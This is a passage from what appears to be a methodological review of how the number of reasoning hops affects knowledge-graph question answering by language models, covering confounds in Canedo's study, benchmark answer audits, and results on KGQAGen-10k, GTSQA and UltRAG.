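To test whether the facts can lower a model's score, researchers would have to use a prompt that lets models use their own knowledge, and run it both with and without the facts. Canedo ran that prompt only with the facts. The nearest available comparison is between the bottom and top rows, where the facts change F1 by +0.699, +0.234, +0.061 and −0.120 at one to four hops.

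The loss at four hops is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two prompts still differ in wording. Only 12 questions have this depth, and the triples contain the complete answer for just four of them. The withdrawal therefore removes the evidence that graph facts in the prompt lower accuracy on deep questions, but it doesn't show that they never do.

Other work suggests that the effect depends on what the model already knows. In *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) gave models a public medical graph while they answered medical exam questions, and accuracy changed by at most 3.4 points. When the facts were invented, the same system raised accuracy by 68 to 79 points, to about 100%.

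Canedo's results fit this pattern if it depends on whether a model can recall a fact rather than whether the fact was in its training data. Wikidata facts help most on one-hop questions, where models score 0.17 without them, and least on four-hop questions, where models score 0.55 without them. Canedo attributes the large benefit to the strict prompt, which stops models without the facts from using their memory. That can't be the whole reason, because the one-hop gain is still 0.699 when those models are allowed to use their memory.

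Extra material can also cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, gave 11 models chemistry questions with and without a search system. On average, a model using search gave wrong answers to 6.7% of the questions it had answered correctly from memory, with a range from 2.7% to 14.1%. Search still raised average accuracy from 37% to 81%.

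### The deep questions came from another test set

All of Canedo's one- and two-hop questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0, and all the deeper ones come from QALD-10. The two groups differ in much more than hops:

| | LC-QuAD 2.0 questions | QALD-10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hops | 1 or 2 | 3 or more |
| Correct answers per question | 3.12 | 7.70 |
| Questions with every answer in the triples | 76 of 82 | 16 of 43 |
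| F1 from memory | 0.231 | 0.427 |
| F1 with facts and the strict prompt | 0.710 | 0.270 |

The clearest warning is that scores from memory rise with every hop, from 0.17 to 0.55, whereas in the ImplicitHop study they fell. An extra hop doesn't make an answer easier to remember, so the questions with more hops must be easier for some other reason. They may ask about more famous things, for example.

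The queries in QALD-10 are also more varied. According to *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset* (2026), they follow 352 patterns, while those in the much larger LC-QuAD 2.0 follow only 45. Usbeck and colleagues intended QALD-10 to be complex and demanding, so a model could do worse on it for many reasons other than the number of hops.

Canedo concludes that none of the study's results by depth can separate the effect of hops from the effect of the choice of test set. This is slightly too strong, because two comparisons each stay within a single test set. With facts and the strict prompt, F1 falls from 0.823 at one hop to 0.567 at two within LC-QuAD 2.0, and from 0.311 at three to 0.208 at four within QALD-10. Canedo expects other studies to have the same problem of separating hops from test sets, since researchers often pool test sets to get a range of depths.

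### Answers missing from the prompt

Taking triples from the correct query didn't guarantee that the answers ended up in the prompt. Canedo checked whether the name of every correct answer appeared somewhere in the triples, leaving out questions whose answer is a number of things:

| Hops | Questions with every answer in the triples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 46 of 46 |
| 2 | 30 of 36 |
| 3 | 11 of 23 |
| 4 | 4 of 11 |

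One of the failures is on the question of where the poet Alexander Pope is buried. The program that matched names to Wikidata entries picked the wrong people, so the prompt contained facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. Under the strict prompt, a model that declines to answer from these facts is following its instructions, but it scores zero.

At least half of the drop from one hop to two has a cause other than missing answers, though that cause needn't be the extra hop. Even if models scored zero on all six incomplete two-hop questions, their average on the other 30 would be 0.68, still well below the 0.82 they scored at one hop. Only four of the four-hop questions are complete, which is too few for a similar estimate.

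Even the complete questions may be unanswerable from the facts. In three of the 11 complete three-hop questions, Canedo found that the answer's name appears in the triples but the answer path doesn't lead to it. A name can occur in an unrelated triple, so a useful check has to follow the path from the seed entity.

Blank responses could also have exaggerated the decline. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini reason before they respond, and in 971 cases they reached the limit of 2,048 tokens before writing an answer. This happened more often on hard questions. Canedo reran those cases with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

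### A size effect that came from different questions

Another experiment varied the number of triples in the prompt. F1 was 0.591 with only the answer path, rose to 0.737 with 25 triples, and fell to 0.649 with 50, so a moderate amount of irrelevant material seemed to help.

But the program had skipped some questions at the two larger sizes. All 125 questions ran with the answer path alone, but only 77 ran with 25 triples and 105 with 50. The 77 were easier, averaging 1.49 hops compared with 2.11 for the full set, and none had more than three. On the 77 questions that ran at every size, the scores were 0.752, 0.737 and 0.730, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. This is the same problem of an uneven hop mix, but here the mix changed between conditions of a single experiment.

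In a separate experiment on all 125 questions, increasing the number of triples from 50 to 200 changed F1 by only 0.007.

### An answer parser that reversed a result

Canedo also asked whether the strict instruction lowers accuracy when the correct facts are in the prompt. This matters because many systems use such an instruction to stop models from making things up.

The scoring program, or parser, looked for a line beginning with "Answer:". The strict prompt required this line, so the parser always found it. Under the permissive prompt, models often replied in ordinary sentences, and a backup routine searched these for the answer. The routine recovered answers from 76 permissive responses and no strict ones, which raised the permissive average by 0.085.

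The permissive prompt scored 0.045 higher than the strict one with the backup routine on, and 0.039 lower with it off. Both differences were statistically significant, even though they came from the same responses. Collecting more responses wouldn't resolve the contradiction, because the difference depends on which responses the parser can read.

With the backup routine on, the two prompts scored almost the same at one and two hops, but the permissive prompt led by 0.133 at three hops and 0.199 at four. This false result would have looked like an effect of the number of hops. The same routine affects the bottom row of the first table, which is another reason not to rely on the apparent harm at four hops.

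*A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) found a similar result when it asked models to explain graph queries in one sentence. The models did better on one-hop queries than on two- or three-hop ones, but hop count no longer had a significant effect once the researchers stopped counting mistakes about years.

Comparing a system with itself can expose a faulty judge. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) compared two copies of the same graph-based system, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One copy won 90% of the comparisons because its answers were longer and appeared first.

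### What the answer path is worth

One conclusion survives these checks. Models need the answer path, but unrelated triples around it do little harm, at least in short prompts.

To test whether the surrounding triples mattered, Canedo kept the answer path in the prompt and the total at 50 triples, then replaced some or all of the others with triples from a different question. Replacing all of them raised F1 by 0.003, with changes at individual hop counts ranging from −0.021 to +0.030. On the 48 questions that models couldn't answer from memory, F1 rose by 0.015, so memory wasn't hiding a drop in F1.

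This experiment used four of the six models. Because the answer path took up so much of the prompt, at most about half of the triples were irrelevant. The irrelevant triples in each prompt all came from one other question, which may make them easier to ignore than the scattered errors in real search results.

Replacing the entire set with triples from another question lowered F1 far more. Under the permissive prompt, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. Nearly all of the remaining score came from memory, since F1 was 0.551 on questions that models could answer without facts and 0.006 on the rest. Under the strict prompt, F1 fell from 0.579 to 0.005, but this drop is less informative because a model that may use only the given facts shouldn't answer when they are irrelevant.

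Canedo tested only a complete answer path or none. In an older study, *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought*, Dai, Hua and colleagues (2024) also built sets of triples from correct queries, but then deleted random nodes to leave partial information. On 2,000 questions from LC-QuAD 2.0, ChatGPT's exact-match score fell from 50.6% to 40.8% with half the nodes deleted and to 19.2% with 90% deleted.

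Replacing the nodes with unrelated ones had almost the same effect, giving 40.3% and 17.6%. Losing true facts therefore seems to matter much more than adding false ones. Dai and colleagues also conclude that larger models are less robust, because ChatGPT lost more points than the small model Vicuna 7B. But ChatGPT started with a higher score, and both models kept about two fifths of their original scores.

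Results from real searches also support this. In the chemistry study, models answered 77.9% of questions correctly when the search found something for every hop and 49.2% when it missed at least one. Some of that gap may arise because harder questions are also harder to search for. Cattaneo and colleagues likewise found that retrieving the needed triples matters more than leaving out unneeded ones, though less so for small models.

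### When extra material does hurt

False leads that resemble the answer path are harder to dismiss than unrelated triples. In *CRiT-QA*, where each distracting chain branches off from the correct one at a different hop, these false leads lowered the F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.0 to 57.3 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 31.2 to 25.2. In the *Jaws* example, a fact about the composer's birth year is more likely to mislead a model than a fact about a museum in Amsterdam.

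Input length can also matter. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on several kinds of task and found that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. Canedo's 50 triples are only about 644 tokens when written as plain sentences, so even 200 make a short prompt. Canedo found no effect, but we can't assume the same for prompts many times longer.

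The effect of retrieving more triples also depends on the model. In *Simple Is Effective*, it clearly lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B but raised that of GPT-4o-mini. A larger set of triples can include more of those needed to answer the question, and a stronger model can evidently pick them out.

Irrelevant material is also a bigger problem for systems that have to search, such as the agents Sánchez tested, than for Canedo's models, which had the answer path in their prompts.

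### An earlier drop between one and two hops

Canedo cites Dai and colleagues as showing that accuracy collapses beyond two hops, but their results show the collapse between one hop and two. They generated questions from documents in DocRED, which covers general topics, and ChemDisGene, which covers biomedicine. The prompt contained all the triples from the relevant document in random order. These are exact-match scores in percent:

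| Model and source | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, DocRED | 73.4 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4, DocRED | 75.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| ChatGPT, ChemDisGene | 57.5 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4, ChemDisGene | 60.9 | 14.7 | 19.7 |

ChatGPT's DocRED score at two hops is about a quarter of its one-hop score, but its three-hop score is less than a tenth below its two-hop score. GPT-4 improves from two hops to three. Compounding error can't produce this pattern, so something other than the number of hops must separate the one-hop questions from the rest. Exact-match scoring may have magnified the difference. These models are also old, and the newer ones in the ImplicitHop study showed no such drop at two hops.

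### Steps that didn't help

When Canedo told models to think step by step and follow one connection at a time, F1 fell by 0.020 at two hops, 0.043 at three and 0.031 at four. Canedo concludes that the steps compounded errors, but the response format may have caused the drop instead. The strict prompt asks for the answer before the evidence, so a model that follows it can't write out its steps before answering. GPT-5 and some of the other models can reason before they respond, so the extra instruction may have added little for them.

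Astaraki and colleagues found large gains from step-by-step prompting when all the evidence was in the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 78.1%, and its average response grew from 10 tokens, little more than the answer, to 262. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 13 points with its built-in reasoning off and 10 with it on. Written steps therefore seem to help most when a model would otherwise answer immediately, as in the controlled experiments on hop count.

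Canedo also split each multi-hop query into separate steps. At each step, the model saw only the correct triples for that hop and the answer from the previous step. F1 was 0.520, compared with 0.578 when the model saw all 50 triples at once and 0.604 when it saw only the complete answer path. Canedo attributes the lower score to the model losing track of the whole problem. Another possible reason is that most of the deep queries weren't chains, so they had no natural sequence of steps.

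Showing a model less of the path at each step doesn't always lower scores. In *Bounded Path Context*, Shan (2026) tested a system that searches a graph hop by hop. On WebQSP, the system's F1 was 0.487 when the model saw only the most recent hop and 0.472 when the model saw the whole path so far. On CWQ, F1 was 0.287 with no history and 0.274 with all of it. The model still saw the full question, and a program kept track of the path.

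A model can answer more accurately when it searches in stages, choosing what to look for next, than when it gets all the evidence at once. In the chemistry study, GPT-4o reached 82.0% when it could search up to five times, compared with 78.1% when it had all the evidence and wrote out its steps. Most of its gain over answering immediately came from writing out its steps, and a smaller part came from searching in stages. The searches could also find useful passages that weren't in the supplied evidence.

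### Controls for the next experiment

Canedo's study has some limits that better prompts and parsing wouldn't fix. All the questions are about public facts that models may have seen in training, so testing the same models on private or newly created facts would be a stronger check. The paper also reports about 40 intervals without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few results near the usual threshold could be due to chance.

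A study of how graph facts affect deep questions should also take these precautions:

- Run every combination of facts or no facts with the strict or permissive instruction, and require the same response format in all four.
- Take questions of every depth from the same source, or at least report each source separately.
- Confirm that the supplied triples lead from the seed entities to every correct answer, and report incomplete questions separately.
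- Compare conditions only on questions that ran in all of them, and count blank or cut-off responses at each hop count.
- Check the scorer by hand on each response format, then run it on two copies of the same system, which should get about the same score.

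## Audits of benchmark answers and datasets built to replace them

Wrong reference answers make scores misleading, even in a well-controlled experiment. In a 2025 audit, Zhang and colleagues checked over 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 knowledge graph datasets by hand and judged an average of 57% correct. They then built their own dataset, KGQAGen-10k, and Cattaneo and colleagues built GTSQA for similar reasons. Results on both suggest that language models usually answer correctly when given exactly the right facts, and that finding those facts is harder than answering from them.

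### What the auditors found

The auditors sampled 300 questions from CWQ, 100 from WebQSP and 60 from each of the others. The table shows some of the results, each with a plausible range for the true value.

| Test set | Questions checked | Judged correct | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-9 | 60 | 61.7% | 49–73% |
| WebQSP | 100 | 52.0% | 42–62% |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.3% | 44–55% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | 60 | 38.3% | 27–51% |
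| GrailQA | 60 | 30.0% | 20–43% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20.0% | 12–32% |

FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions matched to Freebase, had the highest score at 98.7%, although no whole number of correct answers out of 60 gives that percentage. Zhang and colleagues also give a figure of 25% for MetaQA elsewhere in their paper. These discrepancies don't change the overall result, since even the highest figure for MetaQA means that about two thirds of its questions have faults.

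The faults are of several kinds:

| Fault | Question | Reference answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA? | 1984 | He made his debut in 1984 and returned in 1995 |
| Wrong | Who is the daughter of Bill Clinton married to? | Chelsea Clinton | She is the daughter, and her husband is Marc Mezvinsky |
| Outdated | Who is the president of Peru now? | Ollanta Humala | He left office in 2016 |
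| Incomplete | Which animals support the shield in the British coat of arms? | Lion | The unicorn is missing |
| Ambiguous | What was the book written by Charles Darwin? | A list of 153 entries, many repeated | Darwin wrote many books |
| Ill-formed | What is the time zone of the place in the Central Western time zone? | Three forms of government | The question contains its own answer |

The Clinton question takes two hops, but its reference answer is the bridge entity, so the benchmark marks a model correct if it stops after one hop and wrong if it names the husband.

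Two annotators checked each question independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked answers against current facts, even when the graph was older. For example, they faulted a MetaQA question about films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby* because its answers omit a 2023 film, released six years after MetaQA. They also seem to have counted some badly worded questions as incorrect, so the percentages don't show how many answers are false. FreebaseQA scored highest even though they consider many of its questions too simple, so they didn't mark questions down for being easy.

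By Gao and colleagues' earlier count, even a sample made up only of MetaQA's three-hop questions would be about 43% correct instead of 20%. The stricter standard behind the 20% figure probably accounts for much of the difference.

### What a score of 99% means

M-ER scores 99.3% on MetaQA's three-hop questions, but the auditors accepted only a fifth of their MetaQA sample. If both figures applied to the same questions, M-ER's top answer would match a rejected reference answer on at least 79% of them.

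This is possible because an incomplete list can still contain correct answers, and Hits@1 requires only one. The graph that the system searches also still contains the outdated answers. LatWeave returned exactly the reference list for 53.0% of three-hop questions, but Gao and colleagues found only 43.5% of the three-hop reference lists correct. If both teams used the same questions, LatWeave must have reproduced some faulty lists, perhaps because it also mixes up films with the same title.

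A system that scores 99% therefore almost always agrees with MetaQA's labels. It generally has to follow the right relations to do so, since the labels come from following them through the graph. But the score is weak evidence that the answers are true or complete.

Scores on WebQSP can also exceed the 52% found in its audit. GPT-5.5 scored 79.1% without the graph, so many of the rejected references must contain an answer that a well-informed model would produce, or one that GPT-5.5 memorized from the test set.

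Faulty labels can also make hop count appear to affect accuracy when it doesn't. This can happen on MetaQA, where more of the three-hop answers are wrong. The audit doesn't report results by hop count, so it can't show whether the same is true of WebQSP or CWQ. The two datasets have similar shares of correct answers, which suggests that CWQ inherited most of its faults from the WebQSP queries it extends, but the samples are too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points.

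Studies that take shallow questions from one test set and deep ones from another also mix different rates of error in the benchmark answers. Outdated answers favour systems that search an old graph. A system that searches Freebase will find Humala, while a model with newer knowledge will name someone else and be marked wrong.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Exact match can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference answer. The reference answer for the Earth's diameter in QALD-9 is "1.2742e+07", so "12,742 km" doesn't match. In FreebaseQA, "Antonia Susan Byatt" doesn't match "a. s. byatt".

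Zhang and colleagues added a second check that uses GPT-4o-mini to test whether an answer that fails exact match means the same as the reference answer. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on FreebaseQA from 90.4% to 95.7%. The check skips answers that already match, so it can only raise scores.

Cattaneo and colleagues also rescored their results with a language model as judge. Some systems gained much more than others:

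| Dataset and system | Exact match | With a language model judge |
|---|---|---|
| KGQAGen-10k, GPT-4o alone | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| KGQAGen-10k, GPT-4o with Plan-on-Graph | 50.7 | 60.2 |
| KGQAGen-10k, GPT-4o with the supporting triples | 82.5 | 84.9 |
| GTSQA, GPT-4.1 alone | 34.0 | 39.0 |
| GTSQA, SubgraphRAG | 78.2 | 79.5 |

GPT-4o gained little from the second check when it had the supporting triples, probably because it could copy the graph's spelling, whereas a model that answers from memory has to guess the spelling. Exact match therefore exaggerates the benefit of those triples by 6.5 points, and SubgraphRAG's lead over GPT-4.1 on GTSQA by 3.8 points. It doesn't exaggerate the benefit of Plan-on-Graph, an agent that searches the graph, because GPT-4o gained slightly more from the second check with Plan-on-Graph than it did alone.

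### Answers that models already know

A dataset with correct answers can still be too easy to be a useful test of graph systems. FreebaseQA has the most accurate answers in the audit, but GPT-4o got 90.4% of its questions right by exact match without the graph, which leaves little room for a graph system to improve. *UltRAG* (Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5, also without a graph, had Hit scores of 73.0% on WebQSP, 60.5% on CWQ, 68.0% on KGQAGen-10k and 46.4% on GTSQA. KGQAGen-10k is meant to be difficult, but GPT-5 scored higher on it than on CWQ.

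Questions can also be easier than they look for reasons other than memory. In 2019, Min, Wallace and colleagues tested a model on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require combining facts from two paragraphs. Their model read each paragraph separately and never combined facts between them, yet it reached an F1 of 67, comparable to the scores of multi-hop systems at the time.

One way to look for memorized answers is to compare models trained at different times. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, gave three Qwen models questions about films and sport that date from March 2024. The models had no access to outside information. The dates show roughly when each model's training data ends:

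| Questions | Qwen2-72B, June 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, October 2023 | Qwen3-32B, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, all | 24.4 | 34.3 | 43.9 |
| Films, fast-changing facts | 5.4 | 15.6 | 22.3 |
| Sport, all | 16.2 | 23.8 | 32.7 |
| Sport, fast-changing facts | 3.8 | 11.6 | 27.4 |

Asked for Denis Villeneuve's latest film, the two older models named *Dune* (2021) and the newest named *Dune: Part Two* (2024).

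Lin and colleagues argue that general improvement can't explain these gains, because the models' rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, rose by only 6.7%. But a percentage increase in this rating isn't comparable with one in accuracy. The 84-point rise means that people would prefer the newest model to the oldest about 62% of the time, which is a substantial improvement. The first two models' training data also ends only four months apart, so newer data probably isn't the only cause. The results for fast-changing facts are stronger evidence that newer data helped. On sport, accuracy on these facts rose sevenfold, while overall accuracy doubled.

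To keep memorized answers out, the same team built HybridRAG-Bench from research papers published after the models' training data was supposed to end. A language model turns the papers into a graph and writes questions based on paths through it. Models without access to the papers still scored between 20% and 44%, partly because some questions can be answered by reasoning alone. These are Qwen2.5-72B's scores on questions from AI papers:

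| Method | One hop | Two or more hops | Two or more hops, well-connected nodes | What-if questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, step by step | 25.2 | 25.9 | 23.8 | 87.0 |
| Text search | 53.6 | 41.8 | 29.3 | 48.5 |
| EvoReasoner, text and graph | 71.8 | 65.9 | 53.5 | 88.3 |

Without retrieval, the model does equally badly at any number of hops, presumably because it lacks the facts. With retrieval, accuracy falls as hops are added, and it falls by another 12 points when the path goes through nodes with many links. This fits the search explanation, but on bioinformatics papers, EvoReasoner scored about the same with and without such nodes.

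### KGQAGen-10k

Zhang and colleagues started from 16,000 subjects on Wikipedia's list of vital articles and generated questions in four steps:

1. A program takes about 15 of the subject's neighbours in Wikidata, with the triples that link them.
2. GPT-4.1 decides whether these triples can support a specific question with at least two hops. If not, it names entities to explore, and the program adds some of their neighbours.
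3. When there is enough material, GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answers, the supporting triples and a SPARQL query.
4. A program runs the query on Wikidata and compares the results with GPT-4.1's answers. If they disagree, GPT-4o-mini gets up to three attempts to repair the query.

Of the 15,451 questions generated, 10,787 passed. The team checked 300 of these by hand and judged 96.3% correct.

Zhang and colleagues first describe the automatic check as requiring identical sets of answers, but they explain in their error analysis that any overlap was enough. Even a query that runs correctly can answer the wrong question. For example, one question asks which artist created a work about the transit of Mercury, but the reference answer is the painting, *Mercury Passing Before the Sun*, instead of its painter, Giacomo Balla.

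Cattaneo and colleagues, who built the rival dataset GTSQA, also report that 9.4% of the test questions contain their own answer word for word. At that rate, the sample of 300 should have included about 28 such questions, but Zhang and colleagues list only two. They may have missed the others or considered the overlap harmless.

The second problem is that the graph systems often start from an answer. KGQAGen-10k doesn't record which entities each question names, so the systems start from the subject used to generate the question. That subject is one of the answers in 70.8% of the test questions.

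### Scores with perfect retrieval

KGQAGen-10k also makes it possible to test models with perfect retrieval, by putting exactly the supporting triples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy with GPT-4o-mini's second check:

| Facts available | GPT-4o | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Retrieved by a graph system | 60.2 | 27.3 |
| Exactly the supporting triples | 84.9 | 73.8 |

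The graph system is Plan-on-Graph for GPT-4o and Reasoning on Graphs for Llama 2 7B. For GPT-4o, perfect retrieval adds 30.7 points, while Plan-on-Graph adds only six, about a fifth of the possible gain. Most of the shortfall comes from retrieval.

The remaining 15 points aren't all reasoning failures. The accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report appears to be recall, the average share of the correct answers that a model finds, because their accuracy and recall columns are identical under exact match. A model that finds one of two correct answers therefore gets half credit for that question. GPT-4o's first answer was right for 92.2% of questions with the supporting triples and 57.5% without them. Faulty questions account for some of the 7.8% it missed with the triples.

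Still, this is an easy test of reasoning. The prompt contains few entities besides the answer and those named in the question, so a model can often find the answer by elimination. Even Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, reaches 73.8%. A real search can return hundreds of triples, and a system must pick out the right ones. The triples both provide missing facts and make known facts easier to join, so the gain of 30.7 points doesn't show why GPT-4o failed without them.

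Zhang and colleagues don't give results by hop count, so KGQAGen-10k can't show how these gaps change with depth.

### How GTSQA separates depth from width

GTSQA's verified answer subgraphs make such a breakdown possible. A program first samples a connected piece of Wikidata, typically 20 to 100 triples, favouring nodes with few links, which takes it further from the starting point. GPT-4.1 then writes a question that needs a set number of these triples, up to six, and the program checks the question by running its SPARQL query. Only 10% to 25% of candidate questions pass, and a second language model rewords them.

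Cattaneo and colleagues also require the triples to form a tree in which every branch runs from a seed entity to the answer. This prevents questions from naming their own answer. The 1,622 test questions are distributed as follows:

| | 1 seed entity | 2 seed entities | 3 seed entities | 4 seed entities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop | 150 | 150 | 98 | 123 | 521 |
| 2 hops | 150 | 391 | 60 | 0 | 601 |
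| 3 hops | 180 | 270 | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| 4 hops | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Every four-hop question has one seed entity, while most one-hop questions have several, so comparing simple averages by hop count would mix the effect of depth (the number of hops) with that of width (the number of seed entities). Reading down the first column isolates depth, and reading across the first row isolates width.

Every test question also includes only the seed entities it needs, so a system that ignores one of the conditions can't reliably get the right answer.

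The last step kept only questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly twice with exactly the needed triples in the prompt. Of 1,630 candidates, 1,575 passed as reworded, 47 passed only in their original wording, and eight failed. GTSQA is therefore unsuitable for measuring how well GPT-4o-mini joins facts, because the filter removed the questions where joining failed. But it removed very few, which shows that a small model from 2024 could answer almost every question, including those with three or four hops, when the prompt contained only the needed triples.

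### Results on GTSQA

The graph systems in this table all use GPT-5-mini to write the final answer. On its own, GPT-5-mini has a Hit score of 31.4%.

| System | Hit | Share of needed triples retrieved | Triples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 34.0 | – | – |
| Plan-on-Graph | 41.7 | 36.1% | 4 |
| Think-on-Graph | 53.0 | 32.8% | 8 |
| GCR | 56.6 | 40.7% | 7 |
| *Reasoning on Graphs* | 67.5 | 54.7% | 72 |
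| SubgraphRAG | 78.2 | 79.1% | 200 |

On average, barely 1% of SubgraphRAG's triples are among those needed, but it retrieves the most needed triples and scores highest.

Most of these systems fail on questions with three or more seed entities, even at one hop. Cattaneo and colleagues attribute this to the systems searching from each seed entity more or less separately, without prioritizing nodes where the searches meet. In one example, the system must name the genre shared by the painter Johan Georg Schwartze and a painting by Alexander Ivanov in the Russian Museum. The answer is landscape art. GCR retrieved two of Schwartze's genres, landscape art and portrait, but nothing about the painting, so it had no basis for choosing between them. Plan-on-Graph also retrieved the right genre but couldn't identify the painting.

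GCR's weak results on deep questions have a simpler cause. It lists every path from the seed entities in advance, up to a fixed length, so that its language model can write only paths that exist. Listing paths longer than two hops took too long even on graphs of at most 30,000 triples, so Cattaneo and colleagues kept GCR's default limit of two. About 31% of the test questions need three or four hops. One of them asks who wrote the lyrics of the national anthem of the country where the Nauru reed warbler lives:

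Nauru reed warbler → endemic to → Nauru → anthem → *Nauru Bwiema* → lyrics by → Margaret Hendrie

GCR found the first two hops but had to stop at the anthem, so this result doesn't show whether its language model could have handled a third. The same limit may explain GCR's low score of 51.5% on CWQ's deepest questions in *Reward on Path*, if that test also kept the default limit.

Plan-on-Graph failed on the same question for another reason. It found that the bird lives in Nauru, rated this as enough information to answer, and stopped. *Reasoning on Graphs* planned relations that don't exist, such as "native bird", because its training questions never included "endemic to".

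Training data also affects how well systems answer deep questions. *Reasoning on Graphs* scored 67.5% when trained on GTSQA's verified triples and 64.2% when trained on shortest paths, which often miss triples needed for deep questions. The same change raised SubgraphRAG's score by 3.1 points. The benefits were negligible for one-hop questions and grew with the number of hops.

### Newer results by depth and width

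Georgiev and colleagues built UltRAG with some of GTSQA's makers. In UltRAG, GPT-5 writes a query from a list of relations. A neural network then runs the query on the graph and gives every entity a probability of being an answer, which lets the system tolerate small mistakes in the query and missing triples. GPT-5 picks the final answers from the 50 most likely entities. With the seed entities supplied and the needed triples guaranteed to be in the graph, UltRAG's Hit score is 92.7% on GTSQA and 92.0% on KGQAGen-10k, compared with 84.3% and 89.8% for SubgraphRAG, also with GPT-5.

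Georgiev and colleagues also ran the network with correct queries, which shows where the errors come from. The middle columns of this table give the share of questions where the network's top entity was right:

| Question shape in GTSQA | Correct query | GPT-5's query | F1 of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hop, 1 seed entity | 98.7 | 91.3 | 96.2 |
| 2-hop chain | 99.3 | 82.7 | 93.1 |
| 3-hop chain | 97.8 | 77.5 | 85.1 |
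| 4-hop chain | 94.0 | 76.2 | 83.7 |
| 1 hop, 2 seed entities | 100.0 | 93.2 | 90.6 |
| 1 hop, 3 seed entities | 100.0 | 96.9 | 89.5 |
| 1 hop, 4 seed entities | 100.0 | 95.9 | 84.3 |

When given a correct query, the network is nearly perfect on chains of up to three hops and loses only a few points at four. When GPT-5 writes the queries, the network's score falls by 15 points between one hop and four, so most of the decline comes from errors in the queries.

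By contrast, the network's top entity is right more often with three or four seed entities than with one, probably because each seed entity adds a condition that rules out candidates. Even so, the final F1 falls by about 12 points from one seed entity to four, almost as much as it falls from one hop to four.

The loss on wide questions therefore seems to occur when GPT-5 chooses the final answers. It receives the entities' names and probabilities but not the triples that link them, so it may reject a correct answer because it can't confirm every condition. The size of this loss is uncertain because F1 penalizes missing and extra answers, which the middle columns don't measure.

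The final F1 scores on chains are close to what they would be if each hop independently had a 96.2% chance of success, which would give 92.5%, 89.0% and 85.6% for two, three and four hops. But there are only 50 four-hop questions, and when UltRAG could run several queries per question, its four-hop F1 rose to 91.1%, above its three-hop score of 87.6%.

These results depend on favourable conditions. When Georgiev and colleagues had the system search all of Wikidata, with the seed entities still supplied, its Hit score on GTSQA was 86.7%. When the system also had to identify the question's Wikidata entities itself, the score fell to 72.9%. On KGQAGen-10k, the score fell from 90.6% to 84.0%.
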